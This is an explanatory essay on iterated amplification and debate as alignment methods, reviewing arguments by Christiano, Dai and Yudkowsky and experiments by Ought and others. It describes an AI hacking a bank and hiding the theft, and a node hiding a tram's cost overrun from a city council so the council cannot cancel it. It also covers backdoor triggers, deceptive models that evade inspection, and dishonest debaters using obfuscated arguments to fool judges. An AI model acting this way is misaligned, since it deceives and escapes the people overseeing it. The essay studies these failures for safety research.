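Dai argued that the loss would extend well beyond translation. People understand an ambiguous request partly through knowledge they can't put into words, and they use similar knowledge to judge what would be helpful and what would keep the other person in control. An overseer that sees only small pieces would take requests too literally and might not notice that they are ambiguous. Learning these skills from outside experts raises the same problem, because large pieces of input could corrupt the experts, while small pieces would leave out much of what they know.

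Christiano replied that many of the resulting mistakes would be failures of competence rather than of corrigibility. In Dai's example, a person asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the person would object. Christiano wouldn't call this incorrigible unless the system also did something like hide the theft to avoid being corrected. He wants to start from a core of reasoning that avoids such behavior and gets better at modeling people and noticing ambiguity as amplification proceeds. Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, but doubts remained about whether limited overseers could acquire these skills.

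One commenter on the proposal pointed out that doing a task through small explicit steps might be harder than the original task. Machine learning can produce a good translator from pairs of sentences. To translate as well in small explicit steps, the system might need an understanding of linguistics that machine learning couldn't yet provide. It would also have to discover any necessary concepts that linguists hadn't.

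Saunders quotes Christiano's reason for optimism about a similar problem, recognizing what is in a picture. Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge who can't see the image. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend this by saying that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same tree of claims in the opposite direction, from the pixels to the cat.

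Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the game was easier than the task it represents because the debaters had seen the whole picture and already knew which claims to make. In meta-execution no agent sees the whole picture, so the group has to discover that there are ears before it can ask about their shape. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth overseers. He thought people would have to work out how to reason explicitly before the AI system could learn from that reasoning.

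### Whether limited overseers are universal

Losing particular skills would matter less if a large enough group could make up for the loss. Christiano calls an overseer *universal* if enough copies of it can form an arbitrarily capable group. Such a group could still fail at tasks for which it lacks the facts, including some that a single human can do, but its way of reasoning would not limit how capable it could become.

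If overseers that answer only very simple questions were universal, a fixed table of human responses, used enough times, would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behavior. Christiano calls such a table a core for reasoning. If humans are universal at all, some core must exist, since a table could cover every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. A core small enough to check is much harder to find. He gave about even odds that, if amplification works well, it will use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

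Universality may also make the system easier to attack. An entrant in Christiano's contest for criticisms of his approach argued that meta-execution can carry out any computation. One pointer could hold the contents of a computer's memory and another could mark the current position. An input might then describe a program, which the agents would run step by step without any of them seeing anything harmful. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that builds a new program from fragments of code already on the victim's computer.

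Agents that can run any program won't necessarily run every program they find in an input. A sensible group would ask what the input is for, just as a person can read a program without obeying it. But practical systems often turn out to be unintentionally capable of running arbitrary programs, and it is hard to prove that no input could exploit this. Saunders added that limiting what each agent sees may make such inputs harder to detect, so the group could lose the security gained for each agent.

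### Why meta-execution is not enough by itself

In a note later added to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". The note gives no reason, but his 2018 essay contains two likely ones. First, splitting tasks destroys abilities that the group then has to recover from outside sources, and meta-execution provides no safe way to do this. Second, he concluded that the human at each node can't make the group corrigible just by being sensible, because some harmless-looking ways of splitting a question lead to harmful results. People would need a better theory of which ones to avoid.

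Christiano next set out to define more exactly what a group must be able to do. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) introduces *ascription universality*, which is meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system A is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. "Ascription" refers to the beliefs one would attribute to C to explain what it does. Suppose C is a model that designs transit plans, and something in its calculations amounts to a belief that the tram will go over budget. An ascription-universal A would take that belief into account when asked about the cost, even if C's written plan didn't mention it.

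Meta-execution is meant to protect agents by limiting what they read. Ascription universality instead requires the group to know at least as much as whatever might mislead it. For example, if C plans to trick A, the people relying on A should not expect the plan to succeed. Christiano says the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, his idealized tree of humans, has this property.

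The main use of universality is to let an overseer judge a model that it is training. Shah, who summarized the work in his newsletter, explains how this works. Suppose a trained agent chooses one action over another because the overseer gives that action a higher reward. The overseer must then believe that the action is better. If people have good reason to trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and their own, they should also believe that the agent chose well. Shah found this the most convincing of the proposed uses.

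The definition sets a goal without showing how to reach it. Christiano presents it as provisional because he thinks the right version will depend on how people intend to use it. In a discussion of the idea, he said a group can assess many kinds of process by checking how often the process's past statements were true. This fails if a process makes true statements to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Its record would be perfect until then, so the group would have to know what was happening inside the process.

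## Whether a tree magnifies rare malign behavior

If a model gives a malign answer once in 10,000 calls, a tree that calls it 10,000 times will contain at least one malign answer about 63% of the time. If malign answers spread no more easily than honest mistakes, they would stay rare at the root as long as the nodes that aggregate answers filter well. But they may spread more easily. A tree may favor malign answers when it chooses among candidates, and copies of one model may all turn malign together. A group may also work against the person it serves even when every member is cooperative.

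### Choosing the most persuasive answer

A node can often improve its answer by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malign, and the node keeps the most persuasive of 1,000. The chance that at least one candidate is malign is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. If a malign candidate is always the most persuasive, the node returns a malign answer 9.5% of the time, about 950 times as often as a single call would. If all seven nodes of the transit tree chose their answers this way, at least one would return a malign answer about half the time.

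This increase depends on how often the node selects a malign candidate when one is present, not just on the number of candidates. A node that picked one of the 1,000 at random would still return a malign answer only one time in 10,000.

| Chance that a malign candidate wins when present | Rate of malign answers | Compared with a single call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a random pick) | 0.01% | the same |
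| 1% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 10% | 1% | 95 times |
| 100% | 9.5% | 950 times |

A selector that rejects the malign candidate 99 times out of 100 still makes malign answers about ten times as common as they would be with no selection. Selection makes the node safer only if the selector rejects the malign candidate more than 999 times in 1,000.

The arithmetic is certain, but whether malign answers are the most persuasive depends on the models and the question. A malign node can choose whichever figure the selector will find most convincing, while an honest one has to defend the tram's true cost. This advantage disappears if the selector can recognize good answers, for example by running a program or looking up what a finished tram line cost. Extra candidates then help, because they make it more likely that at least one is good.

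A selector that can only partly tell good answers from bad ones can pick at random among its 100 highest-ranked answers instead of taking the top one, a method AI safety researchers call *quantilization*. Each of the 100 then has a 1% chance of being chosen, which keeps the malign rate at or below 0.1% however persuasive the malign candidate is. The drawback is that the node typically gets an answer it ranks around the 95th percentile rather than one of the very best.

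Even a reliable test of whether an answer works may not reveal whether it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies, gives an example. A program might solve a Rubik's Cube while also using the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. Running the program would confirm that it solves the cube but wouldn't rule out that it does something else too.

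Christiano replied that he wants a smarter overseer with some access to the weaker agent's reasoning, along with ways to find situations where that agent would behave badly. He called both hard problems and said he would largely consider his approach doomed if either proved impossible.

He also acknowledged, in the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, that a brute-force search for solutions might find one that attacks the process evaluating it. He answered that the evaluation can use far more computation than the search. The same reasoning applies to a theory that predicts well but nobody can interpret. It might contain an agent with its own aims, but that agent would have to think about how to subvert the system, and a group able to follow those thoughts could find the agent. Christiano agreed with a commenter that this only replaces the problem of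 finding a good solution with the problem of judging one securely. It helps only if people can split the judging into parts that are easier than the original task.

### Copies that respond to the same cue

The 9.5% figure assumes that candidates turn malign independently. Suppose instead that the model is malign on every run of 1 question in 10,000 and on no run of the others. Then either all 1,000 candidates are malign or none is, so the node returns a malign answer only 0.01% of the time. But when all of them are malign, even a perfect selector has no honest candidate to choose, and voting over extra copies doesn't help because those copies are malign too.

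The cue might appear in just one node's question, or every node might be able to detect it. In a 1,111-node tree whose nodes each turn malign independently 0.01% of the time, about 10.5% of runs contain a malign node, and that node usually has only honest neighbors. If a shared cue instead turns every node malign on 0.01% of runs, the average number of malign answers per run is the same, about 0.11, but they all occur in runs with no honest nodes. The independent case is safer if honest nodes usually catch an isolated malign answer, but it can be worse if they rarely do, because it affects about a thousand times as many runs.

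Identical copies of a model with identical inputs will behave alike apart from random choices, but it doesn't follow that some cue triggers malign behavior in them, or that nodes working on different questions would all encounter it. The Decoder reports an experiment in which Owain Evans and other researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. The models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The result shows that a model can behave normally until it encounters such a cue, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately.

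Distillation could pass a shared disposition from one round to the next. In a write-up of a podcast episode on Evans's work, Qureshi describes student models that learned from numbers a teacher model had generated and partly picked up the teacher's preference for an animal. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, as they might in iterated amplification. Removing a teacher's visibly bad answers may therefore not prevent the student from learning the disposition behind them.

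Comparing a model's answers with a human's is also a slow way to find a rare fault. Yudkowsky imagines a tree that exchanges a quadrillion messages, in which a bad model has a one in a million chance of replacing each of a billion vulnerable messages with a malign one. A single run would contain about a thousand malign messages. To leave room for the malign messages, the model has to give each genuine human message a probability one millionth lower than a faithful model would. After a million comparisons, the evidence favors the faithful model by a factor of only 2.7. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. Each one requires a person to think for a day, so together they would take roughly 19,000 years of human thought.

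Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could identify each bad model with a small, fixed number of samples. But he had become pessimistic about relying on many competing models at all, and more hopeful about inspecting a model's internals. Inspection benefits from nodes sharing a model, because examining that model once covers every node that runs it. Hubinger describes a version of inspection in which a human, helped by the previous model, looks for deception whenever the model changes.

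He notes that the checks must come often enough to catch deception as it begins, since a deceptive model may hide it. The new model may also be more capable than the systems it learned to imitate. Hubinger suggests that it might be easier to verify that a model is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses answers by a fixed standard, such as similarity to HCH, rather than by their consequences. A shared origin is therefore most dangerous if models can acquire the same cue for malign behavior and inspection fails to find it before the cue appears.

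### Patterns that spread through a group

Christiano acknowledged in his 2018 essay on security amplification that a tree can also behave badly when no node is malign. Members of a group pass ideas and ways of working to one another, and some spread more than others. He worries that a pattern that spreads well could become a powerful agent with aims that no member holds.

For a mild version, suppose aggregating nodes are more likely to accept a cost figure if it comes with the words "officially confirmed". If the next model learns from accepted answers, it will use those words more often, whether or not anyone confirmed the figure. Even a slight advantage is enough, because if each use leads to 1.1 further uses on average, the phrase becomes about 14,000 times as common after 100 steps. Still, a misleading habit is very different from an agent with its own aims, and Christiano gives no example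 of how one would turn into the other.

Hubinger hopes to avoid the problem because HCH consists entirely of humans. If people control what each human does, all of the optimization should come from the humans and none from the spread of ideas. But controlling every member doesn't by itself control which ideas get passed on, since each member sees only a few messages and would not notice a phrase becoming common across the tree. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a pattern spread from one member to another. When agents misbehave together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, they may have influenced one another, or they may have arrived at the same behavior separately because they were copies.

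Christiano thinks people can probably solve this by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups as well as to individuals. He also says that the tools for analyzing it are missing and that it seems "pretty complicated and confusing." One reader of Yudkowsky's critique objected that there is always pressure toward misalignment, as there is whenever one person works for another. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove that pressure but had never claimed to have done so. He added that human employees bring private aims shaped by evolution to their work. Another reader pointed out that even slight self-interest might corrupt a large group, because nodes near the top command so many others that they have a lot to trade.

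The danger depends on whether the patterns that members pass on most readily are also the ones that serve the user.

### Harmless questions that combine into harmful optimization

Christiano's other example needs only two questions. A group asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound helpful, but he says together they accidentally produce incorrigible behavior.

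In the transit example, suppose the first answer is that the city council wants as many trips as possible within its budget. A second node then looks for the behavior that best fits this description. If the council might cancel the tram when it learns that costs have risen, hiding the increase could look like a good plan, because a canceled tram provides no trips. The second node can arrive at this plan without aiming to deceive anyone, because it treats the description as complete and so counts the council's ability to change its mind only as an obstacle to providing trips.

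Discussing the example, William Saunders asked whether the trouble arises only when the second step uses a better model of the user than the first, since the group could then foresee objections to its own plan. Christiano disagreed. He thought the second question would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and only mild optimization.

Christiano would instead ask what to do given this best guess about the user's values. Unlike a node that simply maximizes the description, a node that treats it as a guess has a reason to check whether it is right. The node should also reject any plan that depends on stopping people from interfering. Christiano thought it looked possible to maintain this attitude through a whole computation, perhaps with a larger tree, but he wasn't sure. He also said he didn't know exactly what the people at the nodes should do to remain corrigible.

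### Yudkowsky's argument about aggregates

Yudkowsky doubts that the people at the nodes could prevent harmful optimization even if they knew what to look for. He illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English produces replies in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argued that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. But because the person can't read the messages, he argues, they have no way to order the food they like.

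He applies this to what he calls a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a tree of people who each work for a day and see only a small part of the problem. A person's good intentions affect only what that person understands. If good people operate the parts of a computer by hand, their goodness doesn't make the program good. Letting them change a symbol whenever they object wouldn't help, because they can't tell which symbols contribute to harm.

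Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. Suppose each person begins the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He sees no way for such people to invent the method unless they are running an AI program they don't understand. In that case, the program's aims, rather than the people's, determine what the group does.

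Christiano agreed that cooperative agents can carry out harmful optimization. He denied that his argument rests on alignment passing automatically from parts to wholes. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing the pressures, and repeat.

Yudkowsky's counterexample refutes the claim that a group of aligned members must be aligned, but it doesn't show that a tree will be malign, because the same people could just as well be running a harmless program. One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* concluded that the members' alignment may hardly matter as long as they do their jobs faithfully. Safety would then depend on the procedure for combining their work, which the commenter thought might be as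 hard to get right as alignment.

Christiano said the remaining disagreement was about whether people can decompose intellectual work, which experiments could test. He suggested that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could replace one scientist working for a year on a problem such as uploading a human brain. The commenter he was answering found that plausible, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, unless they became "human transistors", because ten minutes isn't long enough to absorb what the others have learned. Christiano replied that nobody needs to absorb all of it, since one person can keep the first condition that a theory must satisfy in mind while another keeps track of the second.

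Companies are a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. A reader noted that they achieve more than any single employee could and are usually only moderately misaligned. He attributed this to executives who understand the overall plan. A tree whose upper nodes understand the plan would resemble a company more than a Chinese room. Whether deep trees can work this way depends on how much of the plan one node can read and learn in the time it has.

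Repeating the process also creates a risk that the model's aims will drift. A comment on *Problems with amplification distillation* describes the rounds as "a random walk in the space of minds", with only imperfect local criteria to guide each step. If 100 rounds each shift a model's aims by one unit in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about 10 units, but it will be 100 if every shift is in the same direction. Christiano hopes that corrigible agents will notice and correct such shifts, so that small errors shrink. If each round removes a fifth of the existing shift before adding another unit, the total can never exceed 5 units. This limit assumes that a model remains equally good at noticing shifts after its own aims have shifted, which may not be true.

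### Whether corrigibility survives being split

Wei Dai's doubts about limited overseers also apply to this kind of correction. Splitting a task helpfully takes skill that people can't fully put into words. If several nodes then divide up the work of splitting, Dai argued, none of them may see enough to use that skill. The group could try to relearn it from outside sources, but he asked why anyone would then need amplification, since a model could learn from those sources directly.

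Christiano would count many of the resulting mistakes as failures of competence, as with the AI system that hacks a bank. He thinks incorrigible acts are easier to avoid than misunderstandings because an incorrigible act requires the agent to do something, such as reducing the user's opportunities to correct it.

Dai also asked why people should act as nodes if they would only be following explicit rules, since a programmer could write those rules down. Christiano answered that such a program might be far too slow to run, and that amplification could make it practical. A person answering small questions is also much more flexible than handwritten rules.

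The distinction between competence and corrigibility addresses Dai's worry about honest misunderstandings better than it addresses Christiano's two-question example, where someone has to notice that the second question is dangerous. A node that reads "What behavior is best according to [v]?" can't tell whether [v] points to the rules of a board game or a council's wishes for its city. It could refuse every question of this form, but then the group couldn't do harmless work such as planning a bus timetable. Hiding the context makes each node harder to attack, but it may also hide information the node needs to recognize a harmful step.

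Christiano told Dai that amplification does not automatically preserve alignment. He hopes to prove that each round preserves it, either by requiring more of that round's agent or by changing how the group splits its work. Success depends largely on whether nodes with very little context can reliably recognize the questions they shouldn't ask.

In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split even a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization without becoming human transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, he said progress on easier questions was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

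## Experiments with human decomposition and early trained systems

The research group Ought tried to produce the kind of demonstrations Christiano hoped for. Language models in 2018 could not yet do the work of a node, so Ought used people. The participants' mistakes were real rather than assumed, so the experiments are a useful check on the theory. But the experiments were small, and many of the trees never produced an answer at the root.

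### Reading questions and relay programming

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web application that shows each participant one node of a tree at a time. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. Across all sessions, participants spent a combined total of about 50 hours, including discussion. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per node.

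One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions, too few to show how often the root answer would be wrong. Ought thought that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged that decomposition had proved "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It also concluded that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and became more optimistic about limiting how much text each node could read and write.

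*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes a second experiment, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked one after another on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each programmer worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the work before. They solved four of the 40.

That result looks worse than it is. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the 48 hours of total work averaged 72 minutes per problem. Many chains stopped early, and only 25 had more than five players. One answer counted as a failure even though it was off by only 0.00000001. Ought also pointed out that some participants could not have solved these problems alone, so splitting the work may not have caused their failures.

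The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work, but a line of code that set the first digit of a number incorrectly remained until the end. Goldhaber and Evans think that the program was too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. If 20 later players had each had an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one of them would have found it 88% of the time. But their chances probably were not independent, because each faced the same unfamiliar program with the same short deadline.

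One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players wrote tests for parts of the program, which let their successors check code without understanding all of it.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers by decomposition to having them evaluate answers that way. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six further questions. Each question started a new game with a different judge, who had to decide which expert's answer to that question was honest. The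 experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this method worked reliably. Even skilled participants misread questions or chose the wrong answer by accident, so Ought planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote. It had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of the strategies they found relied on the rules of this game. The trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer at the root.

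The next experiment used small, fixed trees that could be finished. In Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then wrote supporting subclaims and chose quotations to back each one. A second expert added quotations against each step. The judges never saw the review. Some judged whether a subclaim followed from its quotations, and others judged whether the main claim would follow if all its subclaims were true.

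At least four people judged how likely each step was to be true. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the main claim only if every step passed. In the best setting for trees of depth two, a step failed if its most skeptical judge gave it less than about a 23% chance. Trees of depth one had only one step, from the quotations to the main claim, and at depth zero the judges saw only the claim.

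| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without reading the review. But Ought chose the voting rule for each depth after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. Under another reasonable rule, 21 of the 49 depth-two verdicts were wrong, with 9 false claims accepted and 12 true ones rejected.

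The rule that every step must pass also becomes harder to satisfy as trees grow. The depth-two trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges wrongly reject each valid step 19% of the time, independently, they accept a true claim with probability 0.81^4.2, or about 41%, which is close to the 42% observed. Judges who rejected steps at random at that rate would also reject 59% of the false claims. The real judges rejected 96%, so they were detecting some real flaws.

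Ought hoped to reach depth five, where a tree with the same branching would have about 150 steps. To accept even half of the true claims, judges could wrongly reject at most about 0.5% of valid steps. Their actual error rate may be lower than 19%, because some of the rejected trees had ambiguous claims or poor evidence. Still, a deep tree would need either much more reliable judges or a rule that allows some steps to fail.

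#### Where the errors entered

Ought examined the 9 false claims that were accepted under the alternative rule. In 8 of them, judges failed to notice that some key evidence was missing, and in 8 an individual step was too complex. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear, so a judge who read only the quotations could reason sensibly and still be wrong.

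In another tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its criticism of communism and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The mistake came from combining the subclaims, so checking each one more carefully would not have caught it.

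The 12 rejections of true claims had different causes. In 6 of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review suggested that a film was good through two paragraphs of description without ever saying so. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to 8 of the rejections.

Ought lists several further limitations. The experts were its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, and each wrote both a claim and the argument for it. Some participants judged several steps from the same tree. Judges at depth two could read more text than those at depth one, which makes the two depths hard to compare. Even without these problems, confirming a four-point difference in accuracy would take roughly 2,000 trees at each depth. If each judgment had an ε of 0.1%, the study's 2,722 judgments would contain fewer than three errors on average, far too few to estimate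 how errors spread.

Owain Evans announced the study on the forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai later asked why Ought's updates had stopped and what this implied for decomposition as an approach to alignment. Ought went on to work on forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant. Ought's change of direction is weak evidence that decomposition fails, especially since it had described its early experiments as exploratory.

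### Wentworth's reading of the evidence

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the evidence against decomposition was already strong, though he said that his argument was deliberately one-sided and that his considered views were more generous. He cited the relay experiment, in which, according to one participant, the shared notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating work, and eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the problem alone. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have expected this.

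The published record partly contradicts that account. On one problem, called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer. But Wentworth's argument relies more on ordinary experience than on the relay. He argued that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer who knows how to write one, usually produces a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve such problems and still have no good general solution.

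Wei Dai objected that economists attribute many of these inefficiencies to people's differing interests, whereas copies of one person in HCH would share aims. Wentworth replied that startups of about 20 people, where nearly everyone seemed to want the same thing, still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Finding out what others know and what a task will require of them is hard even when they are honest. Another commenter described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week during the pandemic negotiating rules. They saved much of that effort by charging one another for the risks they took.

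Before anyone played the relay, Rohin Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for one of the harder problems. He guessed that they would make the work more than 50 times slower, and he was more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He also argued that a tree of AI copies has an advantage over a company, because working out a good procedure takes the same effort whether ten copies use it or a million, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing it with people should be a high priority.

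The participants in Ought's experiments had little of that preparation. Most relay players worked on only a few problems, and they usually needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of trying to solve as much as possible themselves. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can't coordinate well in ten-minute turns without practice, but they provide little evidence about people who have practiced a method for months.

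A commenter who had worked on engineering teams explained why practice might not be enough. Ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but only by constantly explaining their work to one another until they understand much of the same material. For example, the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change the software, but someone has to know enough about both to notice. He thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time. If he is right, much of the error in a deep tree will come from how nodes split the problem, a source of error that the model with a fixed ε and s leaves out.

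### Early trained systems

In the same period, researchers trained models to do some of the question splitting. Ought fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to break up questions, search Google for each part and combine the results. The model correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard set. On estimation questions, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, its steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

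In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. They trained it without the correct answers, using instead answers that a hand-coded decomposition built from the model's own answers to subquestions. The model still learned the tasks, with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers.

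One of the tasks, finding where an item ends up after 64 identical shuffles of a list, shows why this wasn't guaranteed. The system can ask where the item is after 32 shuffles and then where another 32 would take it from there. If the first answer is wrong, the second question starts from the wrong place, so almost any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If the system split the question all the way down to single shuffles and got each one wrong 0.1% of the time, its final answer would be wrong about 6% of the time.

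Distillation may have kept such errors from accumulating. If 2% of the training answers are wrong in unrelated ways, a model can still learn the rule that explains the other 98%, and its answers may then be more accurate than those it learned from. Distillation wouldn't correct a systematic error, because the model would learn it as part of the rule. The tasks also had exact answers and a decomposition that was always correct, so the experiment did not test the splitting errors that caused problems for Ought's participants.

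Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied the same idea to real text, with human judgment instead of exact answers. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could rate each step without reading the book, because they needed only the text that the model had summarized. The final summaries were usually sensible but matched human quality for only about 5% of books.

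This arrangement reduces the work of supervision but hides inherited errors. If a summary of one chapter names the wrong murderer, a rater at the next level sees only that summary and will approve a new one that repeats the name. High ratings at every node therefore don't show that the final summary is right. The tree can also lose information without a clear mistake at any node. A detail that seems minor in chapter 2 but explains the ending may disappear from the summaries before the model reaches the ending. Later language models can read a whole book in one call, and researchers have used such models as the nodes in experiments on error.

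Experiments with these two systems did not test what happens when the overseer of the training sometimes fails. Richard Möhn set out to test this by adding overseer failures to Christiano and colleagues' system, first in its original form and then in a version that used reinforcement learning. The second version would have tested Christiano's claim that reinforcement learning tolerates rare failures. Möhn left alignment research in 2020. His summary of the project lists a report on first experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks and an analysis of how to build the reinforcement learning version, but no results from that version.

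### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Ought's judges sometimes missed a flaw that an expert could have pointed out. Human experiments on *debate*, in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge, revealed a harder problem. Barnes and Christiano ran these experiments in 2020 with help from William Saunders and others, and described them in *Debate update*. They found ways to counter several tricks. For example, cross-examination could stop a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it meant.

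The debate researchers had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. Their summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* explains that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is flawed. The dishonest debater may not know either, so questioning that debater reveals nothing.

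Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 200 steps. Exactly one step is false, and each seems equally likely to be the error. The judge has time to check three. If the honest debater knew where the error was, the judge would find it at once. Because the debater can only guess, the judge finds it 1.5% of the time. To find it 90% of the time, the judge would have to check 180 steps.

Asking the debaters how confident they are doesn't help much. Both can honestly say that any particular step in a 200-step argument has a 99.5% chance of being true. The judge could reject every such argument because it has one expected error. But debaters might be just as unsure about each step of a correct argument of that length, and the judge would then reject that as well.

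A computer can quickly prove, for example, that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into 200 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the 200 claims is false but can't say which. The judge could run the quick test here, but an AI system may know things from experience that no such test can check.

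A decomposition tree has the same weakness even if nobody is trying to deceive it. If the root asks about each of the 200 ranges, it will receive 200 answers of "almost certainly no divisor here," each reasonable given the information available to its node. If the nodes shorten this to "no", the root concludes that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

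It is still unclear how often such arguments arise outside mathematics. Barnes later noted that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many steps. This is easy with prime numbers. She thought it might often be hard for other questions, and that people might be able to recognize when it is hard.

### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to let the honest debater express doubt without having to locate the error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters split arguments because a computation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps that a human can judge. The debaters therefore follow only one path, down to a step simple enough for a human to judge. Earlier methods required the honest debater to choose a path that led to the error.

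Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different method in 2025. One debater, the *prover*, states a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

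A simplified version with bets shows how this helps with the 200-step argument. The estimator gives each step a 99.5% chance of being true, which is consistent with one of them being false. The prover may challenge any step by buying a ticket for 99.5 cents that pays a dollar if the step is true. A prover who doesn't know which step is false gains half a cent on 199 of the 200 possible tickets and loses 99.5 cents on the other, so the average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without finding the error, because the prover can't find it either.

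Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses if the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only a small change in the probability of the conclusion. The 200-step argument is unstable because a drop in every step's probability from 100% to 99.5% could mean that the conclusion is false.

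This matters most when the prover is honest. Suppose all 200 steps are true but a dishonest estimator gives each one a 99.5% probability of being true. To show that the true rate is higher, the prover would need about 600 checks of similar steps with no failures. The judge can't check that many, so the honest prover needs a stable argument for the same conclusion. A claim that most of 200 comparable tram lines went over budget would be stable if 150 of them did, since changing each probability by half a percentage point changes the expected number by only one.

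The method thus makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win with an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater may still be unable to prove a true claim. The proof also doesn't show that training would produce an estimator that assigns such accurate probabilities. Some important questions may have no stable argument. For example, whether a long program works can depend on every line, as the 41 relay players found.

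## Language-model experiments on accidental errors

The relay players lost hours to one wrong line because nobody had time to check the whole program. A language model can easily repeat a small step many times, so researchers can test whether voting at every step removes accidental errors. Most of these tests use puzzles, because a short program can check every step. Most of the puzzles are also solved as chains, in which each call continues from the one before, so the results apply only partly to trees.

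### A million steps without an error

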